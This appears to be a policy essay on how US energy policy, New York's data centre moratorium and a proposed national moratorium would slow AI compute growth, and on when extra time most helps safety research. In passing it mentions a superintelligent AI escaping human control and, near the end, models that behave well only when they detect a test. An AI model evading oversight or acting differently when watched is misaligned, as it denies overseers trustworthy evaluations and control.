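The American retreat from climate policy since 2025 has therefore sped AI up in some ways and slowed it in others. President Trump kept President Biden's order opening federal land to data centres, but rescinded another that told agencies to consider AI's effect on the climate. The Energy Department ordered several coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. The EPA told companies that, before getting an air permit, they could start building the parts of a site that emit nothing. In June 2025, it also proposed repealing carbon limits on power plants. Aii, an advocacy group that supports these changes, also lists looser environmental reviews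 and faster approval for eleven advanced nuclear projects. The SPEED Act, a bill to make federal permits for AI infrastructure easier to get, passed the House of Representatives in December 2025.

Repealing the 2024 carbon limits on new gas plants would free less power for AI than it might seem. The limits would have required new plants that run most of the time to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide, but only from 2032. They also applied only to plants able to sell a substantial amount of power to the grid, so a turbine serving a single data centre might not have been covered.

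The retreat has also reduced the supply of other kinds of power. In July 2025 Congress cut short the tax credits for wind and solar. Projects now qualify only if they began construction by July 2026 or open by the end of 2027. The economist Paul Krugman points out in *AI Is Power-Hungry* that solar and wind made up almost 90% of the generating capacity America added in the first eight months of 2024, and that the administration has also tried to block new projects. He concludes that Trump is undermining a technology AI needs. Ending support for solar power might therefore delay AI more than the carbon limits would have, which could be an uncomfortable conclusion for someone who wants AI to slow down.

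The retreat has probably made slightly more power available to AI in 2026, because some coal plants are staying open. It may leave less by 2029, because solar farms that would have been running by then are not being built. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

Several limits remain in force in late 2026. Large turbines need permits under the Clean Air Act, and California, the Northeast and Europe have carbon markets. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, requires its biggest utility to stop using fossil fuels by 2045, with an exception for reliability. Ireland has a new grid connection policy. But Congress left longer-lasting tax credits for batteries and nuclear power, which add supply.

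### Who goes without when power is short

A shortage of power for data centres would slow some AI companies more than others. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Smaller AI companies, social media recommendation systems and many other services used the rest. OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15% of the world total.

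The largest developers can take over much of that share by paying more. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks these two companies are the most likely cause.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute forever. Suppose they together have a fifth of it, want their compute to keep growing fourfold a year, and can raise their share to 60% before the remaining users become too hard to outbid. The table shows how long they could keep this up at different rates of growth in total compute.

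| World compute grows each year by | Time until the two developers reach 60% |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 years 10 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2 years 4 months |
| 2-fold | 1 year 7 months |
| 1.5-fold | 1 year 1 month |

Even if an energy policy cut the world's growth from threefold to twofold, the two leading developers could therefore go on as before for about a year and a half. Their share has probably risen since the end of 2025, which would shorten that period. Long contracts may also stop them from taking over other companies' chips so quickly, and Google and Meta have reasons to keep theirs. But a shortage would very likely take some time to affect frontier developers.

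In the meantime, other people bear most of the cost. Smaller developers, universities and independent safety researchers who rent chips must pay the higher price or run fewer experiments. Households can also end up paying more for electricity. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, though some industry observers blame the grid operator's flawed forecasts instead.

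## New York's halt on large data centres

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stopped New York from issuing some of the permits that large data centres need. It was the first statewide moratorium of its kind in the United States. Developers can often deal with a carbon price or a crowded grid by spending more, but they can't buy a permit that the state has stopped issuing. They can still build in other states, so the effect on AI depends on how much data centre capacity they would have built in New York and how much of it moves elsewhere.

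The order covers new and expanded data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 25,000 H100 equivalents. The state's environment department may not give them discretionary permits, which officials can choose to refuse, until the Department of Public Service has studied how data centres affect energy demand, water and air. *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, a press release from Governor Hochul's office, puts the pause at up to a year. The order itself has no end date, as the law firm Phillips Lytle pointed out in *New York State Issues Data Center Moratorium* (2026), so the halt continues if the study runs late.

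Some projects can still go ahead. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the order does not apply to applications the department had already judged complete, or to any local permits. A site that needs only zoning and building approval is unaffected. Developers can't stay below the threshold by splitting one campus into smaller buildings, because the order treats facilities on adjoining land as a single data centre. They could build several 49-megawatt sites in different towns and link them by fibre, but each would need its own grid connection.

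The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. According to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, this includes certain university facilities and Empire AI, a consortium the state launched to support AI research for the public good. The order should not hurt academic safety researchers who use such facilities. Foley & Lardner describe the exemption as covering only specified kinds of research, so a frontier developer might not qualify by arguing that training new models is research.

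### The legislature's bill

Lawmakers had already gone further on 4 June, when they passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 102 votes to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The act would halt permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more for a year, create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres, and require a public hearing before any future permit.

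The order is stricter than the bill on projects already under construction. The bill would exempt them, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), while the order considers only whether the state application was complete. But the bill's other rules would outlast its moratorium. Large data centres would have to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, according to Burns's *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation that could impact existing facilities* (2026). That is a much weaker condition than Ireland's 80%, and probably wouldn't stop many projects.

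Hochul neither signed nor vetoed the bill in the summer. One of her staff called it complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with the legislature continued. In early December the bill had still not reached her, and supporters rallied to urge her to sign it, as Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*.

### Reasons for the halt, and doubts about it

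Governor Hochul's reasons were rising electricity bills, pressure on natural resources and uncertainty for residents. The order says ordinary New Yorkers should not pay for grid upgrades that large customers need. None of these reasons concerns dangerous AI, and in the same press release her office credits her with making New York a leader in AI development.

Environmental groups mostly welcomed the pause. The New York League of Conservation Voters argues in *Getting Data Centers Right* that the state can now set clear expectations before a wave of building, instead of reacting to one project at a time. Assembly member Anna Kelles similarly argues in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response* that officials should know the combined effect of these sites before they approve more.

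The rules that are supposed to follow the halt still have to be written, and researchers interviewed in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) expected that to be difficult. Fengqi You, who studies energy systems at Cornell University, said the hardest part would be getting data, because figures for individual sites are often unavailable or inconsistent. Eric Sjöstedt of Virginia Tech warned against a "blanket solution", since a data centre's effects depend on its location, power source and cooling. Jonathan Koomey, an energy-efficiency researcher, said society needs some data centres, so the question is where to put them and how to limit the harm.

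In November the state was still deciding what to study. According to *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), by the environmental law group Earthjustice, it and 23 other organisations complained that the draft plan dealt mainly with grid connections and neglected energy bills, air, water, climate and noise. At the only technical conference the state had scheduled, on 28 October, presenters assumed that fossil fuels would power data centres until 2035 or 2040. On 16 November the group formally asked for a second conference, on renewable energy, as it announced in *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026).

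A broader study would probably take longer, so the groups that want one may end up extending the halt. But the rules that follow the halt could help AI. Hochul told officials to consider a fund, paid for by data centres, to improve the grid and support new clean power, and she ordered a working group on connecting large customers efficiently. If these work, developers who return to New York afterwards could get power sooner than if there had been no halt.

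### Other states

Maine nearly halted large data centres before New York did. Its legislature passed an 18-month moratorium, as Casper (2026) notes in *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April 2026. Mills supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a development at a former mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026).

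In June Newsday reported that 14 other states were considering pauses, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures. A Georgia bill would stop local governments from permitting data centres until December 2028, but as of 8 June it had only been introduced. Lawmakers in Virginia have also proposed a moratorium. A halt there would affect AI far more than New York's because Virginia has so many data centres.

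Local halts are easier to avoid. A county in Maryland had adopted a two-year moratorium by July 2026, but a developer turned away by one county can try a neighbouring one and may keep the same utility.

Texas has no moratorium, but Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection. ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, paused its connection studies and stopped letting large customers switch on until the audit was complete, according to the newsletter Interconnection.fyi. The pause could affect AI sooner than New York's order, because it applies to finished sites that may already have their chips. Each gigawatt of AI chips kept idle would put the world's compute up to two weeks behind, but only until the audit ended.

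### How much New York would have built

In the order, Hochul cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre requests in the queue of the New York Independent System Operator (NYISO), which runs the state's grid. That much power could run about six million H100 equivalents, or 40% of all AI chips in the world at the start of 2026.

Developers will probably build much less than that. The NYISO Market Monitoring Unit's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) also puts the queue at over 12 gigawatts, but includes factories in the total. Only about half a gigawatt of large projects, mostly cryptocurrency mines, opened in New York in the past decade. In July 2025, when the queue was about 6 gigawatts, NYISO forecasters expected 2.5 to 4 gigawatts of it to be running by 2035. If the same share of 12 gigawatts is running by then, New York would gain 5 to 8 gigawatts, or at most about 0.9 gigawatts a year.

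New York's grid would struggle to supply even that. Since 2019, the state has lost 4.4 gigawatts of capacity to power plant closures and added only 2.9 gigawatts, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026). Its spare capacity for summer has shrunk to 417 megawatts, about a thirtieth of the queue. Most of the large projects in the queue don't plan to generate their own power or to cut their use when demand peaks. Many would therefore have had to wait for electricity anyway, and that wait could overlap with much or all of a one-year halt.

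New York also accounts for a small share of the data centres proposed nationally. Blockspace's *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* puts the Texas queue at about 226 gigawatts of requests, of which data centres make up 73%, or about 165 gigawatts. New York's queue is therefore about 7% the size of the Texas one, and a smaller share of the national total.

Both queues are probably inflated. Many of the Texas requests appear to be "phantom" projects, in which large technology companies consider several sites for the same data centre, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. If companies have done the same in New York, some of the projects that make up the 12 gigawatts already have alternative sites elsewhere and could move quickly.

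### The delay to AI

To estimate the delay roughly, suppose that all of New York's planned data centres are for AI. Suppose also that the world's AI data centres reach 90 gigawatts in 2030 and that compute grows 1.75-fold a year, as the IEA's projections imply. The table shows how far behind the world's compute would be in 2030.

| Capacity missing from New York in 2030 | None moves | Half moves | All moves |
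|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 gigawatts (one-year halt) | 1 week | 3 days | No delay |
| 8 gigawatts (permanent halt, high forecast) | 2 months | 1 month | No delay |
| 12 gigawatts (permanent halt, whole queue) | 3 months | 6 weeks | No delay |

In the first row, every project opens a year late, so New York is always one year's construction behind. The other two rows are deliberately extreme. One uses 8 gigawatts, which the forecasters' higher estimate implies for 2035, not 2030. The other has developers building the whole queue, which nobody expects.

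The last column doesn't include the time it takes to move a project. If each project lost six months by moving, a one-year halt would still put compute about three days behind. A developer has little reason to move if the new site would open later than the old one, so a halt that does end after a year shouldn't delay many projects by much more than a year.

The table also assumes that power is what limits AI. If chips are scarcer than power, the chips meant for New York would go to data centres elsewhere and the world would lose almost no compute. Leading developers could also outbid other customers for the remaining capacity. The one-year halt that Hochul announced is therefore likely to delay frontier AI by a few days at most.

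A permanent halt would be more serious because it would slow the growth of compute. Losing all 12 gigawatts by 2030 would cut that growth from about 1.75-fold to 1.7-fold a year. If New York would otherwise have kept its share of new construction, the three-month delay would continue to get longer after 2030.

### Counting blocked projects

Claims about local opposition across the United States involve much more capacity. One is that opponents have blocked 38 gigawatts of planned data centres, more than the capacity of all the world's AI data centres in late 2025. If all of it would otherwise have been running AI by 2030, and nobody built a replacement, the loss would set the world's compute back by about a year.

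But a "blocked" project may be cancelled, delayed or moved, and these have very different effects. If developers cancelled a quarter of the 38 gigawatts without replacing it, and opened the rest late or elsewhere before 2030, the lasting loss would be 9.5 gigawatts. Compute in 2030 would then be about two and a half months behind where it would otherwise have been.

Some of the cancelled projects would have failed without any opposition because they lacked money, customers or power. NYISO's forecasters expected 41% to 66% of New York's queue in 2025 to go ahead. If the same share of the cancelled projects would have gone ahead, the estimated delay falls to between four and seven weeks. Allowing for duplicate applications would reduce it further. If a company applies in three places but plans to build in only one, and residents reject the other two, the count of cancelled projects rises by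 two but the company loses no compute.

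## The proposed national moratorium, and why people worried about AI disagree over it

New York's halt hardly delays AI because developers can build in another state. A national halt would remove that option, and the United States had about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to impose one, S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June, according to her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

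This bill is openly meant to slow AI, unlike a carbon price or New York's order, and its sponsors give fear for humanity's survival as one of their reasons. People who share that fear disagree about whether to support the bill.

### What the bill would stop

The bill would ban companies from building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law, including work already under way. It would therefore slow the growth of compute unusually quickly, because a ban on new projects alone would let compute keep growing until the sites already under construction were finished.

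Under the proposed moratorium, a site of any size counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. This definition leaves out most ordinary data centres, although some people who liked the general idea feared that the moratorium would stop every kind. It would probably cover a large scientific supercomputer. Universities and safety researchers get no exemption, whereas New York's order exempts some research.

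The ban on upgrades could matter as much as the ban on construction, because it might stop owners from replacing old chips with more efficient ones. The bill doesn't define an upgrade, but it treats server racks as part of the data centre. Owners often install new AI chips in whole racks, so a court might well count a replacement as an upgrade, in which case American compute would almost stop growing.

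The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country has such laws, so American chip companies would at first lose nearly all their foreign AI customers.

The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and finances. The reports wouldn't have to include the number of chips or the models a company trains on them, which someone worried about dangerous AI would most want to know.

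### How the halt would end

The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and met these conditions:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity.
- Workers benefit from AI's economic gains, through policies that prevent job losses and share the wealth.
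- New or upgraded data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies, create union jobs and go ahead only if the affected communities approve.

Only the first condition deals with dangerous AI, and it applies only to products before release. A company could train a dangerous system and use it internally, for example to do AI research, and Congress could satisfy the condition without requiring anyone to check that system.

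Preventing job losses may be the hardest condition to meet, and taken literally, it could keep the halt in place for many years. But a majority in Congress could end the halt at any time by passing another law, even if none of the conditions had been met.

### Jobs, the environment and loss of control

In a video announcing the plan, Sanders presented the halt as a response to the dangers of mass unemployment, damage to democracy and children's development, and a superintelligent AI escaping human control. As evidence, he quoted people who are building or funding the technology.

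The bill's findings follow the same method. Six of the ten warnings they list are about jobs. Another is the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that there is a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping us out. Only one, about a huge data centre in Louisiana, concerns electricity. The environment gets much more attention in the conditions for ending the moratorium.

The speed of AI development connects these concerns. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors argue that Congress is far behind the technology and that slowing AI would give democracy a chance to catch up. Someone can accept this argument without deciding which danger is the most serious, so supporters may have very different ideas of what Congress should do with the time.

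### Prospects after the November elections

In March, PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. But in November, Democrats won both chambers, and voters in 10 states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres. They backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one, according to Edwards (2026), *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*.

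Two weeks after the election, Representatives Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree called for the moratorium outside the Capitol with two newly elected Democrats, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri had just become the first Republican senator to back a federal halt.

Even so, the bill is a long way from becoming law. The current versions lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that a similar proposal would probably return but that its support was unclear. Democratic leaders had not endorsed a halt as of July, when *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reported on the party's divisions. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the party wanted data centres to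 pay their fair share and had not called for a stop to building them.

President Trump has pushed for more data centres, so until his term ends in January 2029, a moratorium would require either him to change his mind or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress to override his veto.

A weaker measure, the Ratepayer Protection Act, has come much closer to becoming law. It would have made states consider rules for charging data centres the full cost of the electricity infrastructure they need. The House passed it, but a Senate Democrat blocked it for not going far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Trump had said he would sign it.

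### Why some people worried about catastrophe support it

Supporters who fear a catastrophe value the bill first because AI developers need data centres and can't hide large ones. One supporter argued that if every country stopped building them, the world would be much closer to ending the race to superintelligence.

Others care more about what a halt would signal. If Congress stopped construction because AI might be dangerous, it would show other governments that a halt is a legitimate policy, and might discourage young researchers from joining AI companies. A carbon price can't send this signal because it gives rivals no new reason to think AI is dangerous.

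Supporters also expect a first law to make later ones easier, because a government that has banned something with the stated purpose of preventing dangerous AI can extend the ban whenever developers find a way around it. Sanders went further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development directly and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the bill went too far. He would consider a temporary pause, even of several years, but not a permanent ban by one country alone.

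The later bill suggests that a halt on data centres need not displace more direct measures, but it doesn't show that proposing the halt first made the bill more likely to pass.

### How much would a freeze delay AI?

One critic, who also wants to prevent superintelligence, thought that even a year-long freeze on construction might delay frontier AI by only months. The critic expected existing data centres to keep running and companies to put their money into better research using the chips they already had, or into power plants for when construction resumed.

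A rough calculation supports the critic's figure. Suppose the world's compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold in a year, three quarters of both existing and new capacity is American, and none of the blocked capacity moves abroad. If American compute stops growing for that year, world compute ends the year about eight months behind where it would have been. If owners can still replace old chips with ones that do 40% more computation per watt, the delay falls to about five months. If upgrades are banned but half of the blocked capacity opens in other countries, the delay is a little over three months.

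But the bill would not expire after a year. The critic assumed that AI companies, investors and national security officials would get it repealed, while supporters are more hopeful about public opinion. Both can accept the calculation and still disagree about how long a halt would last. If the halt lasted, the delay could be much longer, although in the model runs described earlier it ranged from about one year to nine, depending on how close AI is to taking over research when growth stops.

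A related objection is that scarce compute would push researchers towards better algorithms. Eventually one machine might do what now takes a data centre, and a ban on building data centres would no longer stop anyone. Supporters reply that finding such an algorithm takes far more compute than running it. Researchers at MIT compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer's advantage was about 6-fold in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend held up to 10²³, the advantage would be more than 10,000-fold, and anyone limited to small experiments would have seen only a tiny part of it.

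This is good reason to expect slower algorithmic progress under a halt, but existing data centres are large enough for very big experiments. The reply would be stronger for a policy that took chips away.

Another doubt comes from people who think language models will never lead to human-level AI. If they are right, the companies are putting vast sums and much of a generation's talent into a dead end, and a shortage of compute might make them look for something better while they still have the money. The person who raised this possibility still supported a halt, because the argument seemed too clever to trust. Others pointed out that most alternatives would need the same chips. The rapid growth of time horizons in 2026 also makes it look less likely that language models are a dead end.

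### The company it keeps

The same critic worried more that people would come to see AI safety as part of a left-wing environmental campaign, which might lead Republicans to reject later and better proposals. Much of the public opposition to data centres rests on complaints about water and energy, some of which the critic considered wrong. The critic preferred a treaty banning superintelligence, with international monitoring of data centres, and thought the best outcome would be for Sanders's bill to make a pause acceptable to discuss but not pass.

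Supporters can point out that Sanders put human survival at the centre of his announcement. The bill's findings also contain far more about jobs and safety than about the environment. But the public argument has shifted toward energy and the environment. At the November press conference, which Food & Water Watch hosted, McGovern did mention alarm bells about AI, but Pingree spoke of electricity costs, a strained grid and dirty air and water.

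Events have given less support to the fear that the issue would become partisan. Besides Hawley, Republican senator Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums, and some Republicans in state politics have backed them too. The left is also divided. In Jacobin, a socialist magazine, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls the bill a strategic blunder that would probably concentrate wealth further and would not bring AI under democratic control. A halt would certainly make existing data centres more valuable to their owners.

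Opposition to data centres has therefore become less partisan, but this does little to address the critic's worry about weak environmental claims. Republicans joined mainly because of electricity bills, and their support is a poor guide to whether they would vote for limits on dangerous AI.

### Moving abroad

Under a national moratorium, developers who wanted to build elsewhere would have to go to another country, not just another state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also use their data centre model to rank the ten countries it covers by how much the site would be worth in each. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest. If American projects open a year late, the United States drops to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

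The ranking applies to one site of moderate size and doesn't show how many such sites each country could power. Four countries that together host a small part of the world's AI compute could not quickly absorb everything planned for the United States. War in the Gulf could also slow construction in the Emirates, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a delay of a year and a half would drop the country to fourth place.

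Moving also takes time. On average, a project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the Emirates. A company whose American site is a year from opening would gain by starting again in the Emirates only if it expected the halt to last more than ten months. A company that had just won approval would gain by moving even if it expected only a short halt. Because the bill sets no end date, many companies might decide not to wait.

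The sponsors propose the export ban to address developers moving abroad. A developer could build in Finland or Canada, but it could not legally bring American chips there until those countries passed comparable laws, which would give them a strong reason to do so. The ban's effect depends largely on whether officials could enforce it, and chips smuggled into China suggest that some would get through. The ban would also leave chipmakers with few legal buyers, so they would have to cut production or let chips pile up. A stockpile would make a sudden jump more likely when the halt ended.

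A moratorium without the export ban would be much weaker. Politicians who mainly want to protect American electricity customers have no obvious reason to include the ban, because data centres abroad don't raise those customers' bills.

### Competition with China

China is not among the ten countries in the ranking, and the export ban would hurt it less than most other countries. Chinese developers already work under American chip controls, and Huawei makes AI chips that the ban would not cover.

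Many people who fear superintelligence still think an American halt would be a mistake for this reason. The critic of Sanders's bill would rather see powerful AI built in a country with a free press, by companies that employ safety researchers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so that a race they lead carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents. (They say they want democracies to keep their relative lead, and don't call for faster AI overall.)

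Supporters answer that the United States is far enough ahead to stop for a while. In mid-2025 it had about five times China's AI computing capacity. The table shows how long China would need to close that gap if American construction stopped.

| China's compute grows each year by | American compute stays fixed | Americans replace old chips and gain 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 4 years | 23 years |
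| 2-fold | 2 years 4 months | 4 years 6 months |
| 2.5-fold | 1 year 9 months | 2 years 9 months |

The American lead would therefore probably survive a one-year halt, but perhaps not a three-year one. A strict ban on upgrades would make the halt more effective but also end the lead sooner. The gap in capability is smaller to begin with, though Chinese developers would have less to copy if the American frontier advanced more slowly.

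A halt could also encourage China to go faster. Some people worried that the United States would convince China of AI's importance and then slow down alone. Others thought a pause would mainly help developers who are now behind, including those who release models for anyone to download. They also thought terrorists or criminals could use such models once the models were capable enough.

The same difficulty appears in the bill's own evidence, which quotes industry leaders in favour of slowing down. Two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, made their support depend on other countries slowing down too. But the bill's domestic halt would begin whatever China did, and only its export ban would depend on other countries' laws.

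The halt would make more sense as a first step towards an agreement with China. If the United States had already stopped its own construction, it could hardly be accused of proposing a treaty to protect its lead. But it would also have given up something it could have offered in negotiations, and China might prefer to use the time to catch up.

### Allies who want different things

Supporters of a halt disagree about when it should end. The table compares the terms five politicians have proposed, as reported by Siegel, Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) and a Washington Examiner article reprinted in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*.

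| Politician | What would end a halt or make it unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Federal approval of AI products, protection for workers, and strict conditions on new data centres |
| Josh Hawley | A law guaranteeing that electricity rates won't rise |
| Frank Pallone, likely chair of the House energy committee | Federal rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs |
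| Raphael Warnock, for a halt in Georgia only | Projects that don't raise water or electricity bills, pollute, or involve secret deals |

Only Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez ask for anything related to dangerous AI. Pallone would try to pass his rules first and use a moratorium mainly as a threat. If Congress gave Hawley and Pallone what they want, it could end or avoid a halt without any progress on safety.

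AI companies could afford to bring this about, though equipment shortages might get in the way. In the model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an 18-month delay costs a site $877 million, about twice what it would lose if the price of electricity doubled. An owner could pay a good deal towards new lines, solar panels and batteries to avoid that delay and still save money.

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal already sponsor a bill along these lines, the GRID Act, which would make new data centres bring their own power instead of connecting to the grid. It could protect households from higher electricity bills, but it could also push developers towards gas turbines and do little to slow AI once they had the equipment.

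A halt can also end because it no longer serves a political purpose. Hawking (2026) reports in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a pause on data centre approvals in September, before the election, and that the state lifted it in November, after he lost.

Coalitions of people with different motives sometimes last. Opponents of nuclear power and of genetically modified crops in Europe had many different reasons, and they slowed both technologies for decades. Fear of unemployment might similarly sustain opposition to AI. Clean power would not relieve this fear, which would probably grow as AI improved. But people who fear for their jobs may care more about how companies use AI than about what companies develop, and could settle for limits on replacing workers.

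Some safety-minded supporters don't share the fear. One welcomed Sanders's announcement but regretted that he spent so much of it attacking AI's ability to do useful work, which seemed to this supporter to be its main benefit. The supporter wanted to state this disagreement early, to avoid adopting beliefs for the sake of the alliance.

A more durable alliance would need environmental partners who would still object to data centres that ran on clean power. One such group is the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, which opposes economic growth that uses ever more energy and materials. It proposed the Limits to AI Act in November 2026. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) introduces the act as a way to limit AI's threats to both humanity and the natural world. The article treats the size of data centres as a problem in itself. The largest one in 2010 could draw 0.1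 gigawatts, and Nvidia has announced plans for one 100 times larger.

Solar panels would not remove that objection, so these allies would have less reason to leave once the power was clean. But far more people want lower electricity bills, and Congress is much more likely to listen to them.

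## What extra time is worth to safety work, and when

A carbon price or a state moratorium would probably delay AI by days or weeks, and a year-long national freeze by several months. Grace warns against treating a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. A delay's value also depends on its timing, because a month can help safety researchers far more at one time than at another.

A simple formula helps with the comparison:

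*V* = *L* × *P* × *S*

*L* is the length of the delay in months. *P* is how much safety work people get done per month, compared with today. *S* is the share of their results that still apply to the dangerous systems once they exist. *V* is measured in useful months, meaning months of work at today's pace that turn out to help.

| | *L* | *P* | *S* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year gained early | 12 | 1 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
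| Three months gained late | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

The figures are invented. They are based on the assumption that researchers in the late period can study models close to the dangerous ones and have better AI to help them. Early researchers have to guess what those models will be like, and in the example 70% of what they learn goes out of date.

Under other assumptions, the early year is worth more than the three late months. If 80% of the early results still apply, the early year is worth 9.6 useful months. If instead late productivity is no higher than today's, because developers are racing each other and short of compute, the three late months are worth only 2.7 useful months.

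The formula also leaves out lasting effects. Suppose the early year lets the field train a fifth more researchers, and a late period of twelve months follows in any case. At the productivity in the table, that late period is worth 32.4 useful months, and the extra researchers could add 6.5. The early year would then be worth about 10 useful months in total, more than the three late months.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also assumes that extra time is worth more when it comes later. In his tables, he mostly assumes that safety work removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the first few months after AGI exists, but before anyone deploys it widely, the rate is 70% a year. It then drops to 25%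 for a year and keeps falling. At these rates, an extra year before AGI lowers a 20% risk of catastrophe to 18% or 19%, while an extra three months just after AGI arrives lowers it to under 15%. Nobody has measured these rates, so the figures illustrate the view but are not evidence for it.

### What people can do early, and what has to wait

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord listed several ways timing affects work on existential risks. One, nearsightedness, favours waiting, because people who prepare for a distant danger may prepare for the wrong one. Others favour an early start. It is easier to set the direction of a small field than to redirect a large one, and people who learn skills or recruit others early benefit for longer. Serial work, whose steps must follow one another, can't be rushed at the end. Ord recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the following decade.

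That decade ended in 2024, and the need to build institutions is now probably the best reason to want extra time early. Four months after Governor Hochul ordered New York's study of data centres, officials were still deciding what to study, and an international treaty on AI would take much longer. More money or better AI would speed up institution-building only a little. The results also tend to last, since a law that requires outside testing before release can apply to models of almost any design.

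Theory has a weaker record. Critics of pauses argue that most of the theory from before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to experiment on, did little to help make language models safe. Some of it may still apply to later systems, but that experience is a reason to choose a low *S* for work on machines that nobody has built.

A few projects need so much time that a delay of months makes no difference to them. For example, some people want to raise human intelligence first, then have the enhanced researchers solve the safety problem. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects most versions of this to take more than a decade.

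The main argument for gaining time later rather than sooner is that AI can do more of the safety work by then. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September on OpenAI's account of how AI is speeding up its research. Over the same weekend, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described the growing dangers of this acceleration and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is further evidence of this acceleration.

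If AI helps safety research as much as it helps capabilities research, a month of safety work at Anthropic now achieves almost twice what it did in early 2025, and a month in 2027 may achieve even more. The gain for safety could be smaller because success is harder to check. Researchers can measure whether a model has become faster, but when a model behaves well in tests, they still have to find out whether it does so only when it detects a test.

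### Why an early delay may add no late time

A government that slows AI for safety reasons can try to choose when to do so. Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a critical window, a range of capability just short of real danger in which preparation achieves the most. The aim is to spend as much useful time as possible in that window.

A short pause before the window opens doesn't lengthen it. Suppose the window would open in 24 months and close in 36. A six-month pause now delays both dates by six months, so the window still lasts a year. It could become shorter, because chips and methods improve during the pause, which lets developers make up some of the lost time afterwards. If they have made up two months by the time the window opens and four by the time it closes, it lasts only ten months.

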